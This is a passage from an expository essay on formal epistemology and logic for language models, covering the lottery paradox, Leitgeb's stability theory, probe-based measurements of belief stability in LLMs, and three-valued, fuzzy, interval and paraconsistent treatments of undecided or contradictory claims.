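Kyburg gave up conjunction introduction (step 4 of the lottery argument), as did Richard Foley, who defended the threshold rule in the 1990s. On their view, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but irrational to believe that all of them will. This fits the probabilities, since each belief is very likely to be true and the conjunction is certain to be false. But the believer's opinions are now jointly inconsistent, and believing every premise of a valid argument no longer commits anyone to its conclusion. The problem is worst for a system that discards the numbers. If a developer stores a model's accepted claims in a database and runs ordinary classical inference on them, the program can combine the author's 501 beliefs to derive any claim. If the developer keeps the credences, the program can at least check how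 much uncertainty has built up.

Others give up the threshold. One way is to require certainty, a credence of 1, for belief. All the classical rules then hold, but a believer can accept hardly anything about football, medicine or the weather. Another is to drop yes-or-no belief and say of a very likely claim only that it is very likely. A model can still make decisions by weighing how bad each error would be. Suppose missing a harmful post is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one. A moderation tool should then flag any post with a probability above 0.1 of being harmful. A flag at 0.1 is not a belief that the post is harmful, so we shouldn't expect flags to obey conjunction introduction. This approach works well for actions, but it gives no guidance on when a chatbot may state something as a fact.

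Staffel also presents an argument from the philosopher Lara Buchak that no threshold on credence is enough to justify outright belief. Suppose a bus hits your car at night. In one version, you know only that the blue bus company runs 90 per cent of the buses in the area. In the other, two companies run half the buses each, and an eyewitness who is right 90 per cent of the time says that the bus was blue. Your credence that a blue bus hit your car should be 0.9 in both versions. Buchak holds that outright belief is rational only with the eyewitness, because the market share has no causal connection to the accident, and she notes that courts similarly treat purely statistical evidence as insufficient. If she is right, outright belief should depend on the kind of evidence as well as the credence, and a language model's credence of 0.9 does not by itself show what kind of evidence is behind it.

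### Leitgeb's stability condition

*The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb 2014) keeps both conjunction introduction and a form of the threshold rule by requiring that a belief be probable and stay probable given anything the believer does not disbelieve.

In the formal version, which Staffel sets out, a claim is stable if its probability is above 1/2 given any claim that is consistent with it and has a probability above zero. The believer's strongest belief is the conjunction of everything they accept. Leitgeb proved that if this conjunction is stable and its probability serves as the threshold, the claims that meet the threshold are exactly the ones the conjunction entails. The beliefs are then consistent, and any conjunction of them also meets the threshold.

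Staffel gives an example of six possibilities with credences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, which can be pictured as the chances of six teams left in a tournament. "Team 1 will win" is not stable, because its probability is exactly 1/2 even before the believer learns anything. "Team 1 or team 2 will win" is stable. The worst news that leaves it possible is that team 1 is out, and team 2 then has a probability of 0.6, since its credence was 0.3 and the other four teams had 0.2 combined. In general, a group of the most probable teams is stable if its least likely member is more probable than all the teams outside the group combined.

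| Strongest belief: the winner will be one of | Least likely team in the group | All teams outside the group | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Teams 1 to 3 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Teams 1 to 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Teams 1 to 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The proposition that one of the six teams will win is certain and also stable, with a threshold of 1. Thresholds between these values can still produce beliefs that break the rules of logic. At 0.85, the believer accepts "team 1, 2 or 3 will win" (0.91) and "team 1, 2 or 4 will win" (0.85). Together these entail "team 1 or 2 will win", but its probability is 0.8, below the threshold. In Leitgeb's theory, the choice among the permitted thresholds depends on context, including what is at stake and what the believer is attending to.

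Stable beliefs can still be overturned. In an example from Billington, cephalopods usually have no external shell, nautiluses are cephalopods that have one, and Nancy is a cephalopod. We can reasonably conclude that Nancy has no shell, then withdraw that conclusion if we learn she is a nautilus. Leitgeb's condition doesn't require the belief to survive this discovery, because someone who believes that Nancy has no shell and knows that nautiluses have one already believes she isn't a nautilus.

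### How the possibilities are divided

Leitgeb's condition avoids the lottery paradox if the believer treats each ticket as a separate possibility. Suppose the believer learns that every ticket except 1 and 2 has lost. The probability that ticket 1 will lose drops from 0.99 to 0.5, so the claim that it will lose is not stable. The only stable claim is that some ticket will win.

But the believer might instead divide the possibilities into "ticket 1 will win" and "some other ticket will win". The believer then can't state any claim about tickets 1 and 2 alone, and "ticket 1 will lose" is stable at 0.99. So whether the believer can rationally believe that ticket 1 will lose depends on how finely they divide the possibilities, even though the credence is 0.99 either way.

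The World Cup forecast shows how large the effect can be. If the options are "a UEFA team will win" and "no UEFA team will win", with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the forecast is stable and a threshold of 0.6 would permit belief in it. If the options are the individual national teams, the forecast is stable only if the least likely UEFA team has a better chance of winning than all the non-UEFA teams combined, and nobody believes that. A user suggests the first set of options by asking a chatbot "Will a UEFA team win?" and the second by asking "Which country will win?"

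Leitgeb can answer that some ways of dividing the possibilities are more natural than others, and that in a lottery the natural one lists every ticket. Staffel accepts that this answer handles the simple lottery and the bus company's market share, which resembles a lottery among 100 buses, but she doubts that it works in general. Her counterexample is a lottery with ten tickets and only a 10 per cent chance that anyone wins. "Nobody will win" has a credence of 0.9, against 0.1 for all ten tickets together, so it is stable even when the believer lists every ticket. Leitgeb's condition then permits the believer to conclude that each ticket will lose, which seems as unreasonable here as in the ordinary lottery. Staffel concludes that defenders of the theory must either say that it isn't about belief in the everyday sense or add restrictions, which would then provide all of the explanation. Her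 argument depends on intuitions about lotteries that not everyone will share. The theory's dependence on how one divides the possibilities is harder to dismiss, because it follows from the mathematics.

### Measuring stability in language models

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) adapted Leitgeb's condition into a measurement. They tested 12 openly available models, released between February 2024 and March 2025, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The test statements were about where cities are, which conditions drugs treat, and what words mean.

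The credences came from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. For each statement, the probe gave probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither" that add up to one. To train the "neither" class, the researchers used statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They counted a statement as believed if "true" was its most probable class, disbelieved if "false" was, and judgment as suspended if "neither" was. The threshold for each model and subject was the lowest "true" probability among the believed statements, and it ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. Some thresholds are below the 1/2 that the Lockean thesis requires because, with three classes, "true" can be the most probable with little more than a third of the total.

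Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, and a single exception makes a belief unstable. Dies and colleagues replaced it with a proportion. The graded stability of a believed statement A is

γ(A) = (number of other non-disbelieved statements x for which P(A | x) is above the threshold) ÷ (number of other non-disbelieved statements).

Suppose there are 1,000 other statements that a model does not disbelieve. If its confidence in A stays above the threshold given each of 880 of them, A's graded stability is 0.88. To estimate P(A | x), the model's confidence in A given another statement x, the researchers gave the model the sentence "Given x, A" and applied a probe trained on sentences of that form. They needed roughly 700,000 to a million pairs of A and x for each model and subject.

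They also checked whether the probabilities for A, for x and for "Given x, A" were coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution over the nine combinations of true, false and neither could produce them all. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs in any setting were exactly coherent, but the distance to the nearest coherent set was usually small (middle column).

| Subject | Mean stability (median of 12 models) | Distance from coherence (median of 12 models) | Extra movement of less stable beliefs (median of 12 models) |
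|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Drug indications | 0.71 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
| Word definitions | 0.74 | 0.062 | 0.022 |

A distance of 0.015 means a typical adjustment of 1.5 percentage points to each probability. This is only partly reassuring, because the check tested statements two at a time, and hundreds of statements can pass in pairs even if no single probability distribution fits them all. Dies and colleagues also warn that a small adjustment may push a probability across the threshold and change the stability score.

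Stability is related to credence but distinct from it. A statement's probability alone predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability across models, although the typical correlation between two models was modest, at 0.23 to 0.31 depending on the subject. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

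The last column of the table comes from a behavioural test in which the researchers paired believed statements that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the original answer had moved in either direction. The probability moved more on average for the less stable statement in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3 per cent). The differences were small, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero in 24 combinations, were entirely above zero in 11, and were entirely below zero in one. Because most of the differences were in the same direction, a weak general link between lower stability and larger movement is plausible,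 but a stability score does little to predict how a particular model will respond to a particular challenge.

### What probe estimates can and cannot show

The study gives good evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about how its verdicts hold up in the presence of other claims, beyond the probability of each claim alone. The ranking of statements is more trustworthy than the scores. When Dies and colleagues estimated P(A | x) by another method, from sentences of the form "x and A", the rankings agreed to some extent with the original ones in every setting, but the scores clustered towards 1. Those estimates also changed when the sentence was reordered as "A and x", which is logically equivalent. Another type of probe broadly reproduced the main results, and a simpler type did so less well.

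Dies and colleagues trained the probes on statements they had already labelled as true, false or neither, and adjusted the outputs to match those labels. A probability of 0.9 therefore describes how well the model's internal activity separates the labelled classes. These results don't show that the probabilities are the model's own credences, and Dies and colleagues don't claim that they are. A false belief that survives every correction would also score very well on stability, so a high score isn't a sign of accuracy.

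Even a perfect score would not show that a model meets Leitgeb's stability condition. In the 100-ticket lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" remains about 99 per cent probable given that any other single ticket will lose, but its probability falls to 50 per cent given the disjunction "ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win". The study conditioned only on simple statements, not on disjunctions. It also did not test whether models accept the conjunctions of claims they believe, which the stability condition is meant to secure.

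The "neither" class is narrow too. A statement about the invented city of Norminsk is undecided because the city does not exist, so the model has no information about it. But a forecast about the 2030 World Cup concerns real teams and a real tournament, and a borderline case of "tall" concerns a real person whose height everyone may know. A probe trained to recognise invented names may not put either of these in the "neither" class.

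## What undecided means in different logics

In probability theory, every claim is true or false in each possibility, and a credence of 0.6 in a claim means only that the possibilities where it is true have a total weight of 0.6. Other systems give undecided claims a separate status, either by adding truth values between true and false or by letting a claim have no truth value. Excluded middle holds in some of these systems and fails in others, and disjunction introduction also fails in one of them.

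A logic with extra truth values must specify which values are good enough to assert, called the designated values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, a set of premises entails a conclusion if the conclusion is designated whenever all the premises are. Below, only full truth is designated, so disjunction introduction holds if "A or B" is fully true whenever A is.

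### Kleene's strong tables

Łukasiewicz proposed a third truth value in 1921. The Open Logic Project's *Three-valued Logics* quotes his example, the claim that he would be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. He reasoned that his presence would be necessary if the claim were already true and impossible if it were already false. He took his presence to be neither necessary nor impossible, so he gave the claim a value between truth and falsity.

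The American mathematician Stephen Kleene reached a third value from computing. Suppose a program works out whether a claim is true. It may answer "true" (T) or "false" (F), or it may run forever, in which case the value is undefined (U). The negation of an undefined claim is undefined too, because a program can't reverse an answer it never gets. For "and" and "or", the result depends on how the program handles the two parts. If it works on both at once, it can stop as soon as one part settles the matter, and this gives Kleene's strong tables. If it needs an answer for each part before it can report anything, the result is his weak tables. The order of the parts makes no difference, so six rows cover every case:

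| One part | Other part | "And", strong | "Or", strong | "And", weak | "Or", weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | T |
| T | U | U | T | U | U |
| T | F | F | T | F | T |
| U | U | U | U | U | U |
| U | F | F | U | U | U |
| F | F | F | F | F | F |

In the strong tables, "A or not A" is undefined whenever A is, because both of its parts are then undefined. Excluded middle is therefore not a law of strong Kleene logic, although "A or not A" is never false. Non-contradiction fails in the same way. The logic has no laws at all, since any formula is undefined if all its basic claims are.

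A reasoner who adopts these tables loses the two laws that have no premises but keeps all four rules that do. Disjunction introduction holds because a disjunction with one true part is true whatever the other part is. Disjunctive syllogism holds because if "not A" is true then A is false, so a true "A or B" must have a true B. Conjunction introduction and modus ponens also hold, with "if A then B" defined as "not A, or B".

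Łukasiewicz used the same tables for "not", "and" and "or", but he made "if A then A" true even when A is undecided. He accepted the loss of excluded middle and non-contradiction, which is hard to reconcile with his own example. He cannot be both in Warsaw and not in Warsaw at noon that day, yet his tables make this combination undecided. The World Cup forecast has the same problem. Before the tournament, A (a UEFA team wins) is undecided, so the tables make "A or not A" undecided too, even though it will be true whatever the result.

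Kleene's tables can't distinguish "A or A" from "A or not A" when A is undefined, because they use only the values of the parts, and in both cases both parts are undefined. The Open Logic Project mentions "unknown" as a possible reading of U (undefined) in the strong tables. But for someone who doesn't know whether A is true, "A or A" is unknown, while "A or not A" is known. *On degrees of truth, partial ignorance and contradiction* makes the general point that ignorance is not an additional truth value and that truth tables cannot process it. Kleene's tables work well for programs that may never finish, but much less well for people or models that lack information.

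### Kleene's weak tables

The weak tables differ from the strong ones in rows that combine U with T or F. In the weak tables, a compound is undefined if any part of it is undefined, so logicians call U infectious. Disjunction introduction fails because "A or B" is undefined when A is true and B is undefined.

*Editorial Introduction* (Paoli and St. John, 2024) reports Alasdair Urquhart's theorem that a classically valid argument with consistent premises stays valid exactly when every basic claim in its conclusion already occurs in its premises. Disjunction introduction, the step from A to "A or B", fails this test because B can be any claim. Conjunction introduction, modus ponens and disjunctive syllogism pass. The step from A to "A or not A" also passes because it adds no new basic claim, although "A or not A" is still undefined when A is.

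The infectious value in the weak tables suits defective claims but is a poor model of claims that are merely unsettled. Paoli and St. John list "meaningless", "paradoxical" and "off-topic" among the readings that logicians have proposed for it. Even after a UEFA team has won, someone might well refuse to call "A UEFA team won or Norminsk is located in Jamoates" true, because Norminsk is the invented city from the probe experiments and half the sentence is nonsense. But if a UEFA team has won and nobody has looked up the weather, there is no reason to withhold "A UEFA team won or it rained in Madrid on the day of the final".

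Excluded middle becomes valid in both of Kleene's systems if the middle value is designated along with true, as it is for logicians who read the middle value as "both true and false".

### Fuzzy disjunction

Fuzzy logic replaces the single middle value with a range of degrees of truth. If a disjunction takes the higher of its two parts' degrees, "A or not A" can have a degree as low as 0.5, which it gets when A is at 0.5. Disjunction introduction holds in a strong sense, because the degree of "A or B" is never below A's, so "A or B" is fully true whenever A is.

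Another rule, associated with Łukasiewicz, adds the two degrees and caps the result at 1. Logicians call this the bounded sum:

degree of "A or B" = min(1, a + b),

where a and b are the degrees of A and B. Because the degree of "not A" is 1 − a, "A or not A" always gets 1, and disjunction introduction still holds because adding b cannot lower a. The cost appears when a claim is combined with itself. If A is true to degree 0.3, "A or A" gets 0.6, and at 0.5 it gets 1. In ordinary speech, repeating a claim with "or" in between doesn't make it any truer.

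Łukasiewicz's conditional "if A, then B" has degree min(1, 1 − a + b), so "if not A, then B" has the same degree as the bounded sum of A and B. When "or" is read as the bounded sum, excluded middle is therefore equivalent to "if not A, then not A", an instance of the law "if A, then A", which Łukasiewicz had refused to give up.

The two fuzzy rules also give the lowest and highest probabilities that the axioms allow for a disjunction. The higher-of-the-two rule gives the correct probability when one claim can't be true without the other, and the bounded sum does so when the claims overlap as little as possible. As the coin example showed, neither rule works for probabilities in general.

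### The collapse to two values

Might some cleverer formula keep degrees between 0 and 1 and respect all the classical equivalences? Two results show how much stands in the way. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, began with the usual fuzzy rules (the higher degree for "or", the lower for "and", one minus the degree for "not") and added the condition that logically equivalent claims have the same degree. He then took two formulas that classical logic treats as equivalent, both of them ways of writing "if A then B":

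¬(A ∧ ¬B) and B ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B).

Suppose A has degree 1/4 and B has degree 1/3, the values that *elkan feedback*, a University of Edinburgh teaching note, gives students to try. "A and not B" has degree 1/4, the lower of 1/4 and 2/3, so its negation has degree 3/4. "Not A and not B" has degree 2/3, the lower of 3/4 and 2/3, so "B or (not A and not B)" also has degree 2/3, the higher of 1/3 and 2/3. The negation and the disjunction should have equal degrees, but the first has 3/4 and the second has 2/3.

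The same clash occurs whenever A's degree is below B's and B's is below 0.5. Elkan repeated the argument with A and B swapped and with either or both negated, and concluded that the degrees of any two claims must be equal or add up to 1. So if one claim is completely true, every other claim must be completely true or completely false.

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade had already published a more general result in 1988. If a finite collection of claims obeys all the classical equivalences, and continuous formulas fix the degree of each compound from the degrees of its parts, then every degree is 0 or 1. The result doesn't depend on the higher-of-the-two rule, so changing the formula for "or" doesn't avoid it. The higher-of-the-two rule keeps "A or A" equal to A but loses excluded middle. The bounded sum keeps excluded middle, but "A or A" is no longer always equal to A.

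Dropping only excluded middle doesn't always help either. Elkan pointed out that his system still collapses if "equivalent" means equivalent in intuitionistic logic, where excluded middle is not a law. It avoids the collapse if it admits only the equivalences that the fuzzy rules produce, but he thought these allowed too little reasoning.

### Degrees of truth as an answer to a different question

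Dubois, Prade and Philippe Smets replied in the same issue of the journal. They argued that the theorem fails because no serious work on fuzzy logic had adopted Elkan's extra condition in its classical form. One of his two formulas relies on excluded middle. Rewritten with the fuzzy rules, it becomes "(not A or B) and (B or not B)". When A is 0 and B is 0.5, this formula has degree 0.5 and the other has degree 1, and someone who accepts partial truth has no reason to expect them to agree. If a man 1.75 metres tall is tall to degree 0.5, it is natural for "he is tall or he is not" to be less than completely true.

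They added that Elkan had overlooked the difference between degrees of truth and degrees of uncertainty. In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, Dubois and Prade (1994) accepted that the collapse occurs for degrees of uncertainty. They argued that fixed formulas can combine degrees of truth, but that no fixed formulas can handle all the connectives when the numbers express uncertainty about classical claims. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces the long dispute to a confusion between the two kinds of degrees.

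Their distinction explains an example that two other contributors to the same debate, Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, used against fuzzy logic. John Doe's plane has crashed in a remote place and nobody knows whether he survived. If "John Doe is alive" gets a value of 0.5, the fuzzy rules also give 0.5 to "John Doe is both dead and alive", which cannot be true. Defenders of fuzzy logic can agree that this is absurd and reply that the 0.5 measures ignorance about John Doe, and that nobody should apply the fuzzy rules to ignorance.

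In Elkan's own example, a melon is red inside with strength of evidence 0.5 and green outside with strength 0.8. The fuzzy rule for "and" gives 0.5 for its being both, and therefore for its being a watermelon. He thought the value should be higher because the two signs reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets correctly objected that probability would not give a higher value either, since a conjunction is never more probable than its less probable part. Elkan's intuition applies instead to how much seeing a green rind should raise one's confidence that the inside is red.

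In *Elkanʹs theoretical argument, reconsidered*, Trillas and Alsina (2001) found versions of fuzzy set theory that satisfy Elkan's equivalence, but only by giving up the De Morgan laws, which turn "not both" into "at least one is not". In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejected Elkan's paradox but still thought fuzzy logicians needed to give a positive argument for using their logic on vagueness and uncertainty.

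The defence of fuzzy logic succeeds, but it doesn't justify applying fuzzy rules to a language model's confidence. A model's 0.6 for the World Cup forecast is a degree of uncertainty about an event that will either happen or not. The collapse applies to such numbers, so any fixed formula for combining them will break some classical equivalence.

### Supervaluations

A logic can allow truth-value gaps and still keep excluded middle. In 1966 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced supervaluations to deal with names that refer to nothing. To evaluate a sentence with a gap, we fill the gap with "true" or "false" in every possible way and apply the classical truth tables each time. The sentence is true if it comes out true every time, false if it comes out false every time, and otherwise neither. "Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is neither true nor false, but "Norminsk is or is not located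 in Jamoates" is true.

In 1970, Richmond Thomason applied the method to future events to give the supervaluationist answer to Aristotle's sea battle. He pictured time as a tree with one past and many branches ahead. On his account, a sentence about the future is true now if it is true on every branch through the present moment. So before the tournament, neither A nor "not A" has a truth value, but "A or not A" is true.

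Disjunction introduction holds because "A or B" is true on every branch where A is. All other classically valid arguments hold for the same reason, since their conclusions are true on every branch where their premises are. Supervaluations achieve this by giving up truth-functionality. When A has no truth value, "A or A" has none either, but "A or not A" is true. The method works like probability without the weights, with "true on every branch" in place of probability 1.

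Critics find it strange that an "or" claim can be true when neither part is. Suppose "settled" means true on every branch. If A is true outright, it is settled that A, and if "not A" is true outright, it is settled that not A. A classical reasoner would combine these with "A or not A" and conclude that A is settled one way or the other. The supervaluationist has to reject that conclusion, and therefore also proof by cases, at least for arguments that use "settled". The six principles listed at the start are unaffected.

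### Probability intervals

A forecaster may have several plausible models of international football that give A probabilities ranging from 0.2 to 0.7. A single number such as 0.45 would hide this range. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory in which the forecaster instead keeps a set of probability distributions and reports the lowest and highest values they give A, known as the lower and upper probabilities.

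If the probability of A ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 across the set of distributions, the probability of "not A" ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, because the two probabilities add up to 1 in each distribution. The two lower values add up to 0.5 and the two upper values to 1.5, but this does not make the set incoherent. Every distribution in it gives "A or not A" a probability of 1, so the lower and upper values of that statement are both 1. Every distribution also makes "A or B" at least as probable as A, so disjunction introduction holds for both the lower and the upper values.

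Walley interpreted the numbers as betting prices. The lower probability is the highest price at which a person will buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the person will sell one. At prices in between, the person does neither. The forecaster here will pay at most 0.5 in total for tickets on A and "not A", and exactly one of them will pay 1. If the forecaster sells both tickets, they bring in at least 1.5 and the forecaster pays out 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book from these offers.

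Possibility theory, which Dubois, Prade and Smets recommend for uncertain claims, also uses two numbers. The possibility of a claim measures how compatible it is with what someone knows, and its necessity is one minus the possibility of its negation. If nothing is known about A, then A and "not A" each have possibility 1 and necessity 0, while "A or not A" has necessity 1. The possibility of a disjunction is always the higher of its parts' possibilities, but no fixed formula gives its necessity from its parts' necessities. It may be greater than either of them, as "A or not A" shows.

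Two numbers can distinguish a well-supported 0.5 from a 0.5 that is only a guess, which a single credence can't. But using two numbers can also make someone too cautious. Someone who admits every possible distribution, giving A the interval from 0 to 1, will learn nothing about A from any evidence short of proof, because the set will still contain distributions on which A is almost certainly true and others on which it is almost certainly false.

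### Where there is no fact of the matter

Walley's forecaster's lower values add up to less than 1 because the forecaster lacks information. The philosopher Hartry Field has argued since 2000 that credences themselves may add up to less than 1 when the believer suspects that there is nothing to know.

Suppose Tek is borderline tall, everyone knows his exact height, and someone becomes convinced that there is no fact of the matter about whether he is tall. On Field's view, this person should have equally low credences in "Tek is tall" and "Tek is not tall". A credence of 0.5 in "Tek is tall" would suit someone who thinks there is an answer but has no idea what it is. Someone less sure that there is no fact of the matter might give 0.3 to each sentence, with the missing 0.4 reflecting the suspicion that the question has no answer. More information about Tek's height would not reduce this shortfall,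 whereas it might well narrow a probability interval.

Whether excluded middle holds depends on the version of the view. On one version, a believer can give 0.3 to "Tek is tall", 0.3 to "Tek is not tall", and still give 1 to "Tek is tall or he is not", which is more than the sum of its parts. Field later argued for giving up excluded middle where there is no fact of the matter. Credence in the disjunction then falls to 0.6. Both versions keep disjunction introduction.

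The obvious classical reply is a Dutch book. This reply assumes that one of the two claims must be true, which Field questions. The believer should be willing to sell a ticket on each claim for 0.3, taking in 0.6, and will have to pay out 1 when one of the tickets wins. But if there is no fact of the matter, perhaps neither ticket wins and the believer keeps the 0.6.

A better classical reply is to reinterpret the numbers. On this reading, 0.3 is the credence that Tek is definitely tall, another 0.3 is the credence that he is definitely not tall, and 0.4 is the credence that he is neither. These add up to 1 and form an ordinary probability distribution over three possibilities, so a classical reasoner can express everything Field wanted to express without changing the axioms. Field can still ask what credence "Tek is tall", without "definitely", should have, and any classical answer has to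 divide the 0.4 between tall and not tall. People who believe in a sharp but unknowable boundary will readily do this, but others will find any division arbitrary.

The dispute matters little for most forecasts. By the end of 2030, either a ticket on A or a ticket on "not A" will pay, so a model that gives 0.3 to both has made a mistake. The same numbers might be defensible for "tall" and "not tall" when someone is a borderline case.

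### Three separate scores from a language model

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, proposed asking language models for three scores, each from 0 to 1: truth (T), indeterminacy (I) and falsity (F). The scores come from neutrosophic logic, which Smarandache introduced in the 1990s and which places no limit on their sum. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache argue that with probabilities, more uncertainty must mean less truth or less falsity, so ignorance, vagueness and conflict all look alike.

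Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache tested four older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) on 30 April 2026, using one statement for each of five kinds of difficulty. Each model scored each statement five times, for 100 answers in total. In the prompt, they told the model that it was an expert in neutrosophic logic, that the scores need not sum to 1, and that a statement can be partly true and partly false at once. In 66 of the 100 answers, the three scores added up to more than 1, a result they call "hyper-truth".

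A classical interval offers a simple comparison. If T is the lower probability of a claim and F the lower probability of its negation, the claim's probability lies between T and 1 − F. This works whenever T and F add up to at most 1. The last column applies the calculation to the mean scores:

| Statement | Mean T | Mean I | Mean F | Answers with a sum above 1 | Interval from T to 1 − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
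| It will rain in New York tomorrow | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.305 | 14 of 20 | 0.450 to 0.695 |
| The number of stars in the universe is even | 0.160 | 0.865 | 0.280 | 11 of 20 | 0.160 to 0.720 |
| "This sentence is false" | 0.120 | 0.865 | 0.370 | 10 of 20 | 0.120 to 0.630 |
| John is 1.75 metres tall, therefore John is tall | 0.562 | 0.345 | 0.242 | 12 of 20 | 0.562 to 0.758 |
| Lying to save an innocent life is right and wrong at the same time | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 19 of 20 | none |

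In four of the five rows, T and F fit an interval. The two statements with the highest indeterminacy also have the widest intervals, and the statement about John's height has the lowest indeterminacy and the narrowest interval. T, F and indeterminacy sum to more than 1 in these rows because the prompt includes indeterminacy as a separate score, in addition to the gap that T and F already leave. The rows show means, so T and F may still have summed to more than 1 in individual answers.

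Only the statement about lying has mean truth and falsity scores that no interval can match, and they exceed the limit by just 0.075. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache read this as a sign of a real moral dilemma, in which "lying is right" and "lying is wrong" both have some truth. But the models scored a single statement that lying is both right and wrong, not the two claims separately, and a high falsity score for that statement means that lying is not both. The statement is also ambiguous, because an act can be right in one respect and wrong in another without contradiction. A model uncertain about which reading was meant might well give middling scores to both truth and falsity.

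Three scores picked at random would sum to more than 1 five times in six, or about 83 per cent of the time, because the triples that sum to 1 or less fill only a sixth of the cube of possible scores. In their preprint, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache give the random rate as one half, which makes the models' 66 per cent look high when it is lower than chance. A replication by Tony Mason with models from five other companies found a rate of 84 per cent, very close to the random one. Because most possible triples sum to more than 1, such a sum is weak evidence of anything, though these results don't mean that the models answered at random.

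The same models also had to divide a total of 1 among "true", "uncertain" and "false". Under this constraint, mean indeterminacy for the statement about the number of stars fell from 0.865 to 0.482, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache count as suppressed uncertainty. The three options suit that statement poorly, though. The number of stars may be even without anyone knowing it, so "true" and "uncertain" do not exclude each other. A model can express complete ignorance with ordinary probabilities by giving 0.5 to "even" and 0.5 to "odd".

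The paper also blames the last step of a language model's calculation, which makes the probabilities of all possible next fragments of text add up to 1. But that step doesn't limit the numbers a model can write. In the experiment, the models used that step and still wrote scores that add up to more than 1.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge that the prompt invites such scores, that the scores do not measure anything inside the model, and that repeated answers to five statements are not 100 independent observations. The experiment shows that models will use an unrestricted format when offered one, but it gives little reason to think that the format reveals more than an interval would. It also does not test excluded middle or disjunction introduction, because the researchers never asked for scores for a claim, its negation and the disjunction of the two.

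### The approaches compared

| Treatment of an undecided claim A | Value of "A or not A" | Does a true A guarantee "A or B"? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Kleene | undefined | yes |
| Weak Kleene | undefined | no, if B is undefined |
| Fuzzy, higher of the two | at least 0.5 but below 1 | yes |
| Fuzzy, bounded sum | 1 | yes |
| Supervaluations | true | yes |
| Probability intervals | 1 | yes |
| Field, with excluded middle | 1 | yes |
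| Field, without excluded middle | below 1 | yes |

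## Reasoning from contradictory claims without deriving everything

Accepting both A and "not A" is a different problem from being unable to settle A. In classical logic the pair entails every claim, so a database that holds both is useless until someone removes one of them. A merely false entry does less harm because it makes some conclusions false without making every claim derivable. Developers may store thousands of a model's verdicts and can't easily check in advance that none conflict.

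### Lewis's derivation

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis popularized the best-known derivation of explosion in 1932. As before, A is the claim that a UEFA team won the World Cup and B is the claim that it rained in Madrid on the day of the final.

1. A (premise).
2. Therefore, A or B (disjunction introduction).
3. Not A (premise).
4. Therefore, B (disjunctive syllogism, from 2 and 3).

The premises contain no information about rain, and the same steps would prove any other claim in place of B. A logician who wants to accept both premises without accepting every claim has to reject step 2 or step 4, or deny that valid steps can always be chained together.

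Credences can replace the accepted premises. By Suppes's theorem, the uncertainty of a conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Applied line by line, the theorem gives these minimum credences:

| Line | Coherent credences | Incoherent credences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A or B | at least 0.6 | at least 0.8 |
| Not A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | at least 0 | at least 0.6 |

In the coherent case, the uncertainties of "A or B" and "not A" can add up to 1 (0.4 + 0.6), so the minimum credence for B is 0. The same holds for every coherent pair, because credences in A and "not A" sum to 1. In the incoherent case, the uncertainties add up to at most 0.4, so the credence in B must be at least 0.6. B can be any claim, so the same minimum applies to "it stayed dry" and "pigs can fly".

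Credences of p in A and q in "not A" require a credence of at least p + q − 1 in every claim. This is a graded version of explosion, which is complete when both credences are 1 and disappears when they add up to 1 or less. If both credences are 0.8, the minimum is 0.6. This is also the sure gain in a Dutch book, since a bettor who sells tickets on A and "not A" at 0.8 each takes in 1.6 and pays out 1.

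A model with credences of 0.8 in A and 0.8 in "not A" may never carry out this calculation. But if a program enforces the bounds across linked claims, it has to raise B, "not B" and even "A and not A" to at least 0.6. The axioms give "A and not A" a probability of 0, so no assignment can meet all these requirements. Converting the credences into verdicts makes things worse, because at a threshold of 0.75 the program accepts both A and "not A", and the classical rules then yield B without qualification.

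### Giving up disjunctive syllogism

The philosopher Graham Priest published his logic of paradox in 1979. It uses Kleene's strong truth tables, but the middle value means "both true and false", and a reasoner can assert any sentence that has it. Suppose A is both true and false and B is only false. Then "A or B" and "not A" also have the middle value, so a reasoner can assert both premises of disjunctive syllogism but not its conclusion, B.

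Disjunction introduction is still valid in Priest's logic. Excluded middle is too, because "A or not A" always has at least the middle value. "Not both A and not A" is also still a theorem, although some contradictions are true. Modus ponens fails if "if A then B" means "not A, or B", because it is then another form of disjunctive syllogism.

Priest had in mind paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", which he takes to be really both true and false. Few people would say that of a football result. Nuel Belnap had given a more modest interpretation in 1977, in which the values record what information a computer has received.

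### Belnap's computer

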